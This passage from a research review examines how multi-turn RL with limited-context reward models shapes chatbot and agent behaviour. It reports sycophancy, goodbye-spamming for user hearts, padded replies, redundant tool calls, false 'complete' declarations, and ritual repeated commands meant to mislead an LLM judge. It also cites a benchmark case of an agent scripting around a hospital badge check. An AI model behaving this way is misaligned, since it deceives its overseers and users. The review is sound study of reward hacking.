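The smallest model gained about as much on single-turn tests as on multi-turn ones, so some of the improvement is better instruction following. The most impressive result is in the last two columns, where the trained models' scores barely declined as the conversation went on.

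The gains show that a package including a better reward helps, but they don't show whether a worse reward caused the starting models' forgetting. Yang compares StateIF with those models, with proprietary models and with ImpRIF, a method aimed at single complex instructions, but reports no ablation (a rerun with one component removed) in which the reward ignores the old instructions. Yang correctly notes that without the residue penalty, the formula could give full credit to a reply that follows a revoked instruction, but the paper doesn't report training a policy without that penalty. No run separates the effect of the reward from that of the imitation stage.

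### Training against half of the errors

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. Its dialogues last four to eight turns, and its constraints are formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or staying under 80 words. *Persistence* is the share of active rules that a reply follows. *Relapse*, which measures residue from withdrawn rules, is the share of those rules that a reply still follows, excluding rules that replies often satisfy by chance.

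They trained Llama 3.1 8B in stages. In the self-training stage, the model generated replies to new dialogues, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the turns that passed every check, including the one for relapse. A second stage used direct preference optimization on pairs of replies. These are the results on dialogues that included unfamiliar types of rule:

| Training | Persistence | Relapse |
|---|---|---|
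| None | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| Single-turn constraints only | 84.7% | 16.4% |
| Self-training | 85.3% | 24.6% |
| Self-training, then pairs about active rules only | 88.1% | 28.4% |
| Self-training, then pairs mostly about withdrawn rules | 83.4% | 9.4% |

The pairs in the fourth row contrast a reply that breaks an active rule with one that passes, so they train against omission but do not target residue. After this training, omissions were rarer and residue was more common, with relapse up 3.8 points (95% interval 1.5 to 6.4). When the researchers swapped half the labels in the mixed set of pairs as a control, the scores hardly changed, so the content of the preferences mattered, not just the extra training.

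This looks like a clear case of a partial signal doing harm, but probably not of exploitation. Nothing in the description of the pairs suggests that replies were preferred because they relapsed. The self-training stage is stronger evidence, since it used only examples without measurable relapse and relapse still nearly doubled. More likely, the model learned a general habit of obeying formatting rules and applied it to rules that no longer held. It had not lost track of which rules those were. After self-training, it wrote out the exact state of the instructions on 92% of turns in dialogues with familiar rules, but then often followed the withdrawn ones anyway.

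That is closer to neglect, as defined earlier. It is also less general than it appears from the table, because self-training barely changed relapse on Qwen2.5 7B, from 23.0% to 22.0%. None of these runs used RL or a context-limited scorer.

Varshney and Yadav's models followed old instructions for too long, whereas the failure in the almond cake example is dropping one too early. If obedience to constraints generalizes this readily, training on constraints within the scorer's context might also help a policy keep those outside it. Mehta and Chen found a similar effect in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). They trained Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super on single-turn requests with long lists of requirements, using an LLM judge and a bonus for meeting every requirement. On MultiChallenge, a multi-turn benchmark, the model's pass rate then rose by 6.3 points for retaining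 instructions, 9.3 for using facts from earlier turns and 14.4 for editing earlier versions of a text.

In one test conversation, the user opens by mentioning high blood pressure and wanting to lose weight. Some turns later, the user requests a week of workouts to share with a training partner who has asthma and wants to gain muscle. None of the original model's eight attempts addressed the user's weight loss, but five of eight did after training. Mehta and Chen suggest that a request with pasted source material spreads its requirements over a long text, much as a conversation does.

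That training had no earlier turns for the judge to miss, so it did not test a context-limited reward model. However, the policy's training on constraints in a single message carried over to old constraints. This makes it harder for a policy to learn to treat old constraints differently from recent ones, which is one step in exploiting such a reward model.

### Agreeing with the latest message

Contradicting an earlier answer differs from dropping a constraint because the user often pushes for the contradiction. Suppose that in turn 3 the policy gives a recipe for a mousse that needs a night in the fridge, and in turn 9 the user writes, "Two hours should be enough, right?" Many mousses do set in two hours, so a scorer that receives only turn 9 may give 0.75 to "Yes, two hours is fine" and 0.65 to a reply that says this one needs the full night, because the first is friendlier and looks just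 as accurate. A scorer that also receives the recipe could take 0.30 off the first reply for contradicting it, which would put the second reply ahead.

More context solves this only if the scorer deducts more for the contradiction than it adds for agreeableness. Context may also be unnecessary, since if the user insists that whales are fish, a scorer that can detect this error can penalize agreement from the last message alone.

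Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with a user's view whatever its merits. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench to measure it over five turns. In the debate setting, the model receives a position to defend, and the user disagrees four times in the same words, without giving an argument. In the other two, the user uses anecdotes and supposed evidence to push a stereotype or a false belief. *Turn of Flip* measures how long the model holds the expected position, and *Number of Flip* counts its reversals.

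In debates, Qwen2.5 7B held its position for 0.83 turns on average and reversed itself 2.63 times, while Qwen2.5 72B held its position for 4.90 turns and almost never reversed itself. The 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an older experiment in which ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?"

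Hong and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, amplifies sycophancy. Their debate results support this mainly for small models. After one message of disagreement, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B kept its position in 94% of cases and the tuned version in 45%. The figures for Qwen2.5 7B were 71% and 15%. But the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama was almost as firm as its base version, and the tuned Qwen2.5 72B was firmer, keeping its position in 100% of cases compared with 89% for its base version. Base models also tended to repeat the same output from the second turn on, which may explain some of their firmness.

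In the debates, the disagreeing user never states which side the model took, so a scorer that saw only the last exchange could not recognize a reversal. A user pressing a false belief generally states the belief in the message. If short context windows caused the sycophancy, tuning should increase it more in debates than on false beliefs. This was roughly true for the small models, since Hong and colleagues found no clear difference between base and tuned models on false beliefs. But a debatable question also gives the model no fact to rely on, which would explain the same pattern. The study did not examine any reward model.

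Some of the sycophancy clearly has another source. When a model had let a false belief pass, the researchers asked it directly whether the belief was true, and it answered correctly in 51% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. The models could often have corrected the belief, and a scorer would not have needed the early turns to notice that they hadn't.

SYCON-Bench also counts every change of position as a failure. *FIGS* (2026), a newer benchmark, criticizes SYCON-Bench because its user never gives a valid reason to change and its judge labels each reply separately, which misses gradual retreats. *SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to as many as 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the model's previous reply. These are all evaluations, whereas *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trains on modified SYCON-Bench items. However, it fills the earlier turns with synthetic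 replies, so the policy never has to stay consistent with its own earlier answers.

### Rewarding consistency

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used the policies' own conversations to train them to play a human chat partner, a student with a certain learning style, or a patient in therapy. Such simulated people drift out of character. For example, a patient with depression may seem cured after a few kind words, which makes the simulation a poor training partner for a therapist model.

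The researchers defined three measures of consistency. Let $P$ be the persona, $r_t$ the simulated person's line at turn $t$, and $J$ a judge's verdict, 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. The first two measures are

$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t), \qquad C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

Prompt-to-line consistency compares each line with the persona. Line-to-line consistency compares it with everything the simulated person has said before, and the line gets no point if it conflicts with any of it. Q&A consistency, the third measure, uses five multiple-choice questions about the persona, which the judge writes and the simulated person answers during the conversation.

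The measures can give different results. In one sample conversation, a man whose persona grew up in Wisconsin says he comes from the Pacific Northwest and works in search and rescue, then tells a rescue story. The story contradicts the persona but fits his earlier lines.

Abdulhai and colleagues used only prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model first by imitation and then with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an RL algorithm that estimates advantages with a learned value function instead of a group mean. The policy received both the persona and the conversation, but the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, received only the persona and the line it was scoring. This is almost exactly the kind of multi-turn RL with a context-limited reward model that this report covers, because the judge did not receive the simulated person's earlier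 lines.

| Simulated person | Prompt-to-line, before training | After imitation | After PPO | Line-to-line, before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.992 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 0.800 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 | 0.681 |

Nearly all of the chat partner's improvement came from imitation. For the other two, most of the improvement came from PPO, and it lasted in conversations of 60 lines, where the patient scored 0.877, compared with 0.571 before training. The persona is an early constraint that is always included in the judge's input, and the policy learned to keep it.

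Some of the improvement may be noise in the judge. In one printed conversation with a student, the judge three times labels a line a contradiction after writing that it fits the persona, so an apparently consistent student scores 0.4.

The last column of the table matters more for contradiction. Suppose a patient mentions two brothers in line 4 and claims to be an only child in line 30. If the persona includes nothing about siblings, both lines earn full reward. The student and the patient could have become much better or much worse at avoiding such contradictions during training, but Abdulhai and colleagues report no line-to-line scores for the trained models.

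A reply that asserts nothing can satisfy all three measures, because it contradicts neither the persona nor any earlier line. In the sample conversations, the judge approves "Thank you for sharing your passion for nature", and another simulated person earns a perfect score while twice thanking her partner for his interest in her story. The Q&A measure does little to catch such replies, because the simulated person has the persona in its input when it answers, and a conversation made up of such replies contains nothing that would change its answers.

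It is unclear whether training exploited this. A separate judge rated the trained patient at 35% for informativeness and 40% for adaptivity, compared with 72% on both for the trained chat partner. Those ratings cover only ten conversations per task, and there are no ratings from before training. The consistency reward might have made the patient evasive, or patients who keep to a guarded persona might reveal less.

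### Violations beyond the window

No published experiment appears to show violations or contradictions rising during training specifically beyond the scorer's window. In some experiments, though, training increased violations that the reward did not cover. Mehta and Chen trained another version of Nemotron on questions about documents and then tested it on office tasks. The share of tasks it completed rose from 13.5% to 21.5%, but the share of cases in which it broke at least one of the task's rules also rose, from 34.7% to 40.0%. For a version whose reward penalized forbidden changes, the share with broken rules fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. However, the rules were often in inboxes and spreadsheets, not in early turns that a judge had missed. A model that gets further into a task also has more chances to break a rule.

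A reward can also leave instruction following no better or worse. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025), GRPO with a reward for correct math answers improved reasoning but not instruction following.

A rise in dropped constraints does not necessarily mean that training taught the model to ignore history. Varshney and Yadav's checks covered the whole dialogue, yet their final model did worse than the original on Multi-IF, a benchmark in which constraints accumulate over three turns. Accuracy at turn three fell from 40.0% to 33.6%, but accuracy at turn one, where there is no history to ignore, fell by nearly as much, from 73.5% to 67.8%. The more likely cause is that the model had trained on only a few types of rule.

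The available studies show that training can greatly reduce forgetting when its signal covers the current state of the instructions, and that training against omission alone can increase residue. They establish less about contradiction. Small tuned models give in more readily than their base versions, but nobody has traced this to a scorer's limited context window. Abdulhai and colleagues have released their code, so computing a line-to-line score for the trained patient would be an easy first step.

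## Do policies learn to restate, re-ask and close conversations for reward?

A context-limited reward model could encourage a policy to repeat what the user has just written, ask for something the user has already supplied, or say goodbye to someone who isn't leaving. These behaviours waste the user's time even if they don't contradict anything. For example, suppose a user says "no nuts" early in a conversation, and the reward model's input no longer includes that message by turn 12. The question "Is there anything you don't eat?" might then be scored as considerate, although the user has to repeat the answer.

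In several training runs, restating, re-asking or closing the conversation increased because of the reward. Such runs were hard to find for dropped constraints. It is harder to tell whether these rewards went wrong because they were computed from only part of the conversation.

### Goodbyes and hearts

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict those hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward for a 70-billion-parameter chat model. The smaller model received up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message and the reply. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in the smaller model's million training examples.

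The policy generated four replies to each prompt and trained on the best one, a simpler procedure than GRPO. The weights on two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, stayed the same, and only the weight on hearts changed. The table shows the results, including those from a live test with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Messages with "bye" | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score |
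|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% | – | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.0% | +9.7% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | +28% | 1.28 |

Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. In one conversation with the most heavily trained version, a user kept typing gibberish and the model kept saying goodbye. In another example, a user said hello partway through a conversation, and the high-scoring reply returned the greeting and added that it had been nice chatting. Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, but more than half of the rise in "bye" had already happened at the lower weight.

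The scorer probably learned to favor goodbyes from its training data, where messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart because users often give hearts as a conversation ends. A scorer given full conversations could have learned the same association. Truncation is an especially poor explanation for the gibberish conversation, which was short enough for a ten-turn window to include the previous goodbyes.

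The scorer may still have used the history badly. A goodbye mostly deserves a heart when the user is leaving, so a good scorer would check for that. This was hard to learn from the data, because each example had one reply and one label, and training never compared a goodbye with a different reply to the same history. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a heart may reflect the user's own messages or earlier replies instead of the latest one. They measured the effect of such training by splitting up the pairs in a public preference dataset, and the scorer's accuracy at picking the better reply dropped by only 3%. The small drop suggests that this training works for preferences in general, but it doesn't show that the scorer could tell a timely goodbye from a premature one.

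The scorer may have been right about hearts. Real users, who could see the whole conversation, gave 28% more hearts. The goodbyes explain little of this increase. If "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, raising its share from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change in the replies.

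Hearts measure only part of what users need. The falling helpfulness score is weak evidence of this. It comes from one of the training rewards, not from a separate evaluator, and putting more weight on hearts leaves less weight on helpfulness.

The reward applied to one reply at a time, so it also did not penalize the policy for the later turns lost when a premature goodbye cut a conversation short. Showing the reward model more history would not change this. A reward based on the rest of the conversation, like the one Jiang and colleagues predict from logs, could count that loss. Han and colleagues instead suggest optimizing for hearts only among replies that already score well on helpfulness. They reason that a goodbye should score well on helpfulness when the user expects one and poorly when the model repeats it every turn. The policy exploited a biased reward, but there is little sign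 that it exploited history the reward model did not read.

### Covering every possible answer

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) trains a policy to play the human in everyday conversations. The policy receives the beginning of a conversation and has to write the real speaker's next line. Both the policy and the judge were 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. For each conversation, the policy wrote 16 candidate lines, and the judge compared each with the real one. A candidate could earn up to 1 point for having a similar meaning and up to 1 for including all the relevant information. GRPO then updated the policy using the total scores.

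The judge's scores rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 if the policy reasoned before it answered, but the policy got worse at predicting people. The average log-probability it gave to the real lines fell from −3.56 to −4.4 without reasoning and to −10.2 with it. Part of that fall may be because RL tends to narrow what a policy writes, which makes any particular human line less likely even if the policy's own lines are good. Narrowing less easily explains the results of a blind comparison over 100 conversations, in which human annotators preferred the untrained model's line to the real one 36.5% of the time but never preferred a line from either judge-trained policy.

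Those policies learned to write very long replies, ask needless clarifying questions, reaffirm details of the conversation, repeat recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in parentheses. Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and tried a reward based on length, and the policies learned new tricks in response. They don't report how often each trick occurred, so needless questions may have been common or just memorable.

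The paper defines both criteria by comparison with the real reply and does not state whether the judge also received the earlier turns, which could matter for the copied turns. Suppose one speaker has just said that the train leaves at six, and the real reply is "Six? Then we should go now." A candidate that repeats the sentence about the train shares some information with the real reply. A judge without the conversation could not recognize the copy, but a judge with it might give the candidate the same credit, because neither criterion mentions originality.

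The criteria are enough to explain most of the behavior, even if no history was missing. The policy has no way to tell which of many plausible lines the person chose, and the completeness criterion rewards it for including the right information without penalizing it for the rest. Restating, asking and offering alternatives in parentheses all cover more possibilities. The criterion for similarity of meaning should have limited this, but apparently the small judge did not enforce it.

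All the tricks were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. If Opus received the same input as the small judge, its advantage came from judging better, not from having more context. But the policies had trained only against the small judge, and a policy trained against Opus might have found other tricks that worked on it.

These policies asked more needless questions, whereas Meta's heart-trained models asked fewer follow-up questions. Each policy moved toward whatever its scorer rewarded, and limited context alone would not predict either change.

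### Repetition with nothing hidden

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly, in an experiment outside conversation, that a reward can produce repetition even when the scorer has the full context. An agent answers chemistry questions by calling tools, for example to look up a compound and then its molecular weight. A program compares the agent's calls with a reference list for each question, which contains 3.15 calls on average.

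Suppose that the reference has $L$ calls, the agent makes $n$, and $m$ of them match. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{m}{L}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2m}{L+n}.$$

Recall does not depend on $n$. An agent that makes the three correct calls and 15 useless ones has a recall of 1, the same as an agent that makes only the three correct calls. The first agent's $F_1$, which combines recall and precision, is $6/21$, or about 0.29.

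Dariani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B for 100 steps with each kind of reward. The precision and recall in the table are for tool names.

| Reward | Calls per question | Calls to a tool already used | Episodes with no answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% | 19.7% | 98.3% |
| $F_1$ | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 94.3% | 90.0% |

With the recall reward, the agent nearly always found the right tools but almost never answered the question. The program received every call as input under both rewards, so unread history cannot be the cause. The rewards differed in whether they penalized extra calls.

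Even here, the reward may fail to discourage some of the repetition rather than encourage it. The reward encourages calling a tool again with new arguments, because the new call might match a reference call that the agent has missed. But it neither rewards nor penalizes an exact duplicate, which cannot raise recall. The 49.6% figure includes both kinds of repetition because it counts any repeat call to a tool, whatever the arguments.

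The completeness criterion that Gandhi and colleagues used is a conversational form of recall. This suggests that giving the scorer a longer input may not fix restating, because a judge that receives the whole conversation can still reward padding if its instructions cover only what a reply should include.

### A judge without earlier turns

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, used a judge that was not given the earlier turns. They trained agents to choose actions based on images, in tasks such as crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole. At each turn, the policy described the current state, predicted the next one and chose a move. The judge, a small model called GPT-4.1 nano, received the true state and the policy's text for that turn only. An accurate description earned 0.5 and an accurate prediction another 0.5, on top of the reward for completing the task.

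Late in training, agents in the frozen lake task relied on stock sentences such as "The player will be at the position of the gift", where the gift marks the goal. The player is there in one example, but in another the gift is still above and to the right. Wang and colleagues call this reward hacking and found it more pronounced when they assigned credit to individual turns.

The missing turns explain this at most partly. The judge had the true state, which is all it needed to check a prediction. It was also instructed to reject any prediction that gives no direction from the player to the goal, unless the player has already arrived. The stock sentence should have failed in the second example, so if it earned credit there, the judge misapplied its rules. Earlier turns would have helped in one way, by showing that the policy kept writing the same sentence whatever the state. This could have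 warned a judge that an occasional correct prediction was luck.

Stock phrasing does not prove exploitation, because the agents' language also became shorter and more uniform in runs without the judge's reward. The agents also did better at their tasks with the full method than with the basic one, although the success rate on the frozen lake task only rose from 71% to 74%.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues replaced a yes-or-no judgment with an $F_1$ score. A model converted the policy's text into a list of positions and relations, and a program compared it with the true list. They also kept a running record of the sentences the policy wrote most often. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a reply lost 0.1 if it matched one of those sentences and its $F_1$ was below 0.7.

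Suppose the true list has three relations and the policy states two, of which one is correct. Its $F_1$ is 0.4, so a stock sentence would incur the penalty, while a newly worded one with the same mistake would not. An accurate stock sentence is also exempt, which makes sense because some states do recur. The record supplies the information about past sentences that the judge lacked. The paper doesn't compare how often stock sentences appear with and without the penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty helped.

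### Does the answer change anything?

Penalizing every repeated question would be a mistake, since people change their minds and some details are worth confirming. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, propose a way to measure whether a question was useful. After the user answers, they compute how likely the policy's next action is given that answer, and how likely the same action would be if the answer had been "No information found." The difference is the question's reward:

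$$r_t^{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, o_t, y_{<k}) - \log \pi(y_k \mid h_t, \varnothing, y_{<k})\Big].$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation up to and including the question, $o_t$ is the user's answer, $\varnothing$ is the placeholder, and $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the tokens of the next action. If the answer raises each token's probability from 0.50 to 0.80, the reward for the question is about 0.47. If the user had given the answer earlier, each token's probability without the new answer might be 0.78, and the reward would be only about 0.03.

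If the placeholder had the same effect as averaging over all the answers the user might give, the expected reward would equal the mutual information between the answer and the next action, given the history. This measures how much the answer reveals about the next action beyond what the history already reveals, so it is zero when the history determines the answer. A real placeholder only approximates that average, though replacing it with other text or random tokens changed the mean reward by less than 7%.

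Rewarding information is risky because a vague question can draw out a long answer that changes a great deal. Kong and colleagues limit this risk by multiplying the information reward by a gate, $\sigma(-s/T)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the task scores within a group of rollouts and $T$ is a constant. If all the rollouts do equally well at the task, the gate is at its maximum of 0.5 and the information reward supplies a signal that ordinary GRPO would lack. As the task scores spread out, the gate falls toward 0 and the task reward dominates.

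Of the 10% of turns with the highest information reward, 58.8% were targeted questions about a missing detail and 12.4% were generic open questions. Those shares depend partly on how common each kind of question was to begin with, so the ablation that removed the gate is more informative. Without the gate, generic questions became much more frequent, and both the conversations and the replies got longer. The policy's probabilities in the formula depend on the full history, so needless questions again became more common even though the scorer's input was not truncated.

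On two of the three benchmarks, the number of turns also rose and then fell during training, and on one of these the information reward became concentrated in the first few turns. This is a desirable pattern, since a policy should ask about allergies, for example, before it suggests a dessert. Fewer questions are not always better, as a baseline method without the information reward shortened its conversations from the start and often acted before it had enough information.

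The test also separated useful actions from useless ones in customer-service tasks. Kong and colleagues labeled actions after the fact, counting repeated clarifications, repeated tool calls, empty messages and a few other errors as "meaningless". Feedback shifted the next action by an average of 0.380 after a good action and 0.017 after a meaningless one. The second average pools all kinds of meaningless action, so it doesn't show how the test performs on repeated questions alone.

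The measure also has a weakness there, because it depends on the policy's own use of the history. If the policy has lost track of "no nuts", asking again will change its next recipe, so the question will earn a good reward even though the user has had to answer twice.

### A criterion for redundancy

An evaluator that sees the full conversation history, rather than the policy, should judge which questions are redundant. A question is *redundant* if the conversation before it already contains the answer and nothing since has put that answer in doubt. With the user's response hidden, the evaluator either answers the question from the earlier turns or abstains. If its answer matches the user's, the question was redundant.

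By this standard, "Is there anything you don't eat?" is redundant at turn 12, but "Is it an allergy?" isn't, because "no nuts" doesn't settle whether traces matter. "Does 'no nuts' still apply?" is useful if the user has just asked for pecan pie, but redundant if they have just asked for something quick.

Redundant questions need to be counted both as a share of all questions and as a number per conversation, because a policy could improve either measure without getting better at choosing what to ask. It could lower the share by adding trivial new questions, or lower the number by asking less, as Meta's heart-trained models did with follow-up questions.

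Recaps need a different test, because a recap repeats the history by definition. The evaluator can delete the recap and compare the two versions of the reply. The recap is redundant if the shorter version is at least as good for the user. A summary of the dates before the policy books a nonrefundable flight would be useful because it gives the user a last chance to catch a mistake, while saying "no nuts, as you asked" for the twelfth time would be redundant. Recaps and closing questions also appear in a counseling experiment, where they are harder to classify because summarizing what a client has said is part of the job. A simple measure for goodbyes is how often the user continues with the same request afterward.

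As with dropped constraints, only an increase in these behaviors during training could suggest that the reward causes them. In one example from Gandhi and colleagues, a speaker's cat has run away, and the model asks where the cat went, although the conversation has already covered it. That model had learned only by imitating human dialogue, without a judge.

To connect an increase in redundant questions with missing history, researchers would also have to sort those questions by whether the scorer's input included the earlier answer, a step that none of these experiments included.

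## Do policies learn to put good behavior where the reward model looks?

A policy could exploit a context-limited reward model by keeping a good behavior in the turns that affect the score and letting it lapse elsewhere. If the score depends on the opening turns, a policy could ask about allergies at turn 1, earn a good score for the whole conversation, and still suggest almond cake to a user with a nut allergy at turn 12. If only the last reply counts, it could be careless until then. It could also perform a *ritual*, an action that serves mainly as a display for the reward model. For example, saying "I've checked this recipe against everything you told me" is a ritual if the policy has checked nothing.

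Training runs with software agents provide fairly good evidence of ritual and some evidence about endings. The evidence on early placement comes from tests of judges, which show what a policy could exploit but not that any policy has learned to exploit it.

### Ending the task early

A policy can save its good behavior for the last turn only if it can identify which turn is last. The user usually decides when a chat ends, but an agent often ends its own task by declaring it finished.

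*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trains agents to navigate a simulated app. The agent receives an instruction such as "From page_0 to page_6". Each turn, it sees one screenshot and either clicks an icon or declares the task complete. A program computes the reward, which depends mainly on the final turn.

In one run, the agent's outputs became much shorter early in training while its reward rose quickly. The researchers found that it was choosing "complete" too soon or too often instead of learning which icons to click. The agent had made the scored turn come sooner rather than saving its good behavior for that turn.

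It is unclear why this was rewarded. The paper defines the multi-turn reward as 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise, so a false "complete" should earn nothing. The paper's single-turn reward gives up to one point each for the right type of action, a click in the right place, an explanation that matches the action, and the correct format. A "complete" action gets the location point automatically and the explanation point if its text mentions the "target page", so a false declaration of success with that phrase would earn at least two of the four points. The shortcut would make sense if the run used a similar reward, but the paper gives no formula for that run.

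The researchers fixed this by limiting the available actions mostly to "click" actions, after which output length stayed stable and the reward rose gradually. This presumably works because the simulator can detect the target screen without the agent declaring it. A chat has no equivalent signal that the user has what they need.

In a later test on screenshots from real apps and websites, the agent chose "complete" in 221 of the 230 cases where that was correct. It was right in only 622 of the 971 cases that called for a click, and the paper does not report how many of the 349 errors were false completions. The paper also gives no success rate for the run with the shortcut, so the evidence for exploitation is incomplete.

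### Rituals for a judge

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained agents to repair software and use a command line. Their reward has three parts, two of which can be positive. The outcome reward $\alpha$ is 1 if the final result passes the task's tests and −1 if it fails. The stage reward $\beta$ is 1 or −1 for each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug or verifying a fix, depending on whether the agent met that stage's goals. Programs check some of those goals and an LLM judge assesses the rest. Without the third part, a step earns

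$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,\beta & \text{if the rollout succeeds,} \\ -1 + 0.2\,\beta & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

The stage reward applies only in groups where either no rollouts or at least 75% of rollouts solve the task. In all other groups, each step earns $\alpha$.

When every rollout fails, $\alpha$ is the same for all of them, so the stage rewards alone determine the ranking. Steps earn −0.8 in a stage that passes and −1.2 in one that fails. If half of the rollouts pass a given stage and all take the same number of steps, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, as large as in a group where half of the rollouts solve the task. So on tasks the policy cannot solve, satisfying the judge can earn as large an advantage as a real solution does on other tasks.

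Wang and colleagues foresaw that the policy might exploit this. They reasoned that if a stage calls for repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could mislead the judge by running the same test several times. They therefore added a third reward, $\gamma$, which can only penalize. A program checks for six patterns, including a third consecutive run of the same command, commands that do nothing, scripts that only print fixed text, and a command rerun within a stage when nothing has changed. A step that matches one earns at most −1, even in a successful rollout where it would otherwise have earned 1.5.

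The test-rerunning example was only a prediction, but the researchers did observe ritual when they repeated a 30-step training run without the penalty. The policy's repeated commands rose to 66.8% above the starting model's level, whereas training with the penalty produced almost none. Without the penalty, the policy also printed fixed text and ran placeholder commands. The paper does not report how many of the repeated commands were tests, so it is unclear whether the trick they predicted was common.

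The model trained without the penalty learned the rituals but still improved at its task. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the starting model solved 44.0% of the tasks, the model trained without the penalty solved 49.4%, and the model trained with it solved 56.0%. A rising benchmark score therefore does not rule out that a policy is also learning rituals.

The researchers also trained a model on the outcome reward alone but do not report how often it repeated commands, so the judge may not be responsible for the whole increase. The count of repeated commands uses the same rules as the penalty, so a policy trained against those rules might learn rituals that the count misses, such as slightly varying a pointless command. The higher benchmark score suggests that this was not a serious problem here.

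Limited context probably played at most a small part. The judge received the agent's work in chunks of up to 16,384 tokens, while the agent's own context could reach 128,000. Claude Fable 5.1 audited 5,912 stage rewards and found 4.84% of them wrong, most often because the judge had ruled on incomplete context. The paper does not report whether those errors favored ritual. A judge could mistake four identical test runs for persistence even with no text missing from its input, and this would still be deceptive inflation.

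### Good turns first, a violation last

Putting good behavior early would raise a policy's reward if a good start made the judge more lenient about what came later. A different team's paper, *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang et al., April 2026), reported signs of such leniency using Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of agent transcripts. Both transcripts in a pair involve the same tools and request, and the judge has to pick the better one. The pairs cover planning, recovery from errors, requests that the available tools can't help with, and requests that the agent should refuse.

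About 70% of the transcripts come from ordinary agent runs, and the rest contain deliberate alterations, many so small that the worse transcript still looks competent. A panel of LLM judges supplied the labels. Two people who independently judged 291 of the pairs mostly agreed with each other.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens. The below-chance results mentioned earlier, for inputs beyond 32,000 tokens, apply less directly to training than they might seem to. The longest single transcript has fewer than 30,000 tokens, so the longest inputs apparently contain both transcripts of a pair. A reward model that scores one conversation at a time would receive shorter inputs. Very long pairs must also be rare, because even in the category with the longest transcripts the average is about 6,500 tokens.

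Sorting the results by number of turns gives a different picture:

| Turns | Accuracy, LLM judges | Accuracy, purpose-built scorers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The LLM judges did better on the longest conversations than on the shortest, while the purpose-built scorers fell almost to chance. The rows contain different mixtures of tasks, so they do not isolate the effect of length, but a large number of turns was not enough by itself to make the LLM judges fail.

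The finding most relevant to early placement is "compliance inertia", the researchers' term for a failure in judging long transcripts. Judges often didn't penalize a safety violation in the final turn if the agent had been helpful and harmless until then. In one example, an agent helps hospital staff with a series of technical problems. The user then asks for a script to disable a security check that requires a supervisor's badge. One version of the agent refuses, and the other supplies the script.

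The paper gives no rate for this error, and the benchmark has only 51 pairs about refusal. On those pairs, the LLM judges were 41% to 85% accurate and the purpose-built scorers 49% to 59%. With so few pairs, the scorers' results are indistinguishable from guessing.

The hospital example also can't show that good early turns make a judge more lenient. Both transcripts share the same opening, so any credit for it goes to both. A direct test would give a judge the same violation with and without the helpful opening and compare the penalties.

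Even a judge that did become more lenient might not reward the violation. Suppose it averages its ratings of twelve turns, with 0.9 for a good turn and 0.1 for a violation. A conversation with eleven good turns and a violation scores about 0.83, while one with twelve good turns scores 0.90. Training would therefore discourage the violation unless something else about it raised the score by more than 0.07, such as the user getting what they asked for. In a conversation of one turn, the same violation would lower the score by 0.80, which is much harder to offset. The order of the turns doesn't change the average, so putting good turns first would help only if the judge gave more weight to early turns.

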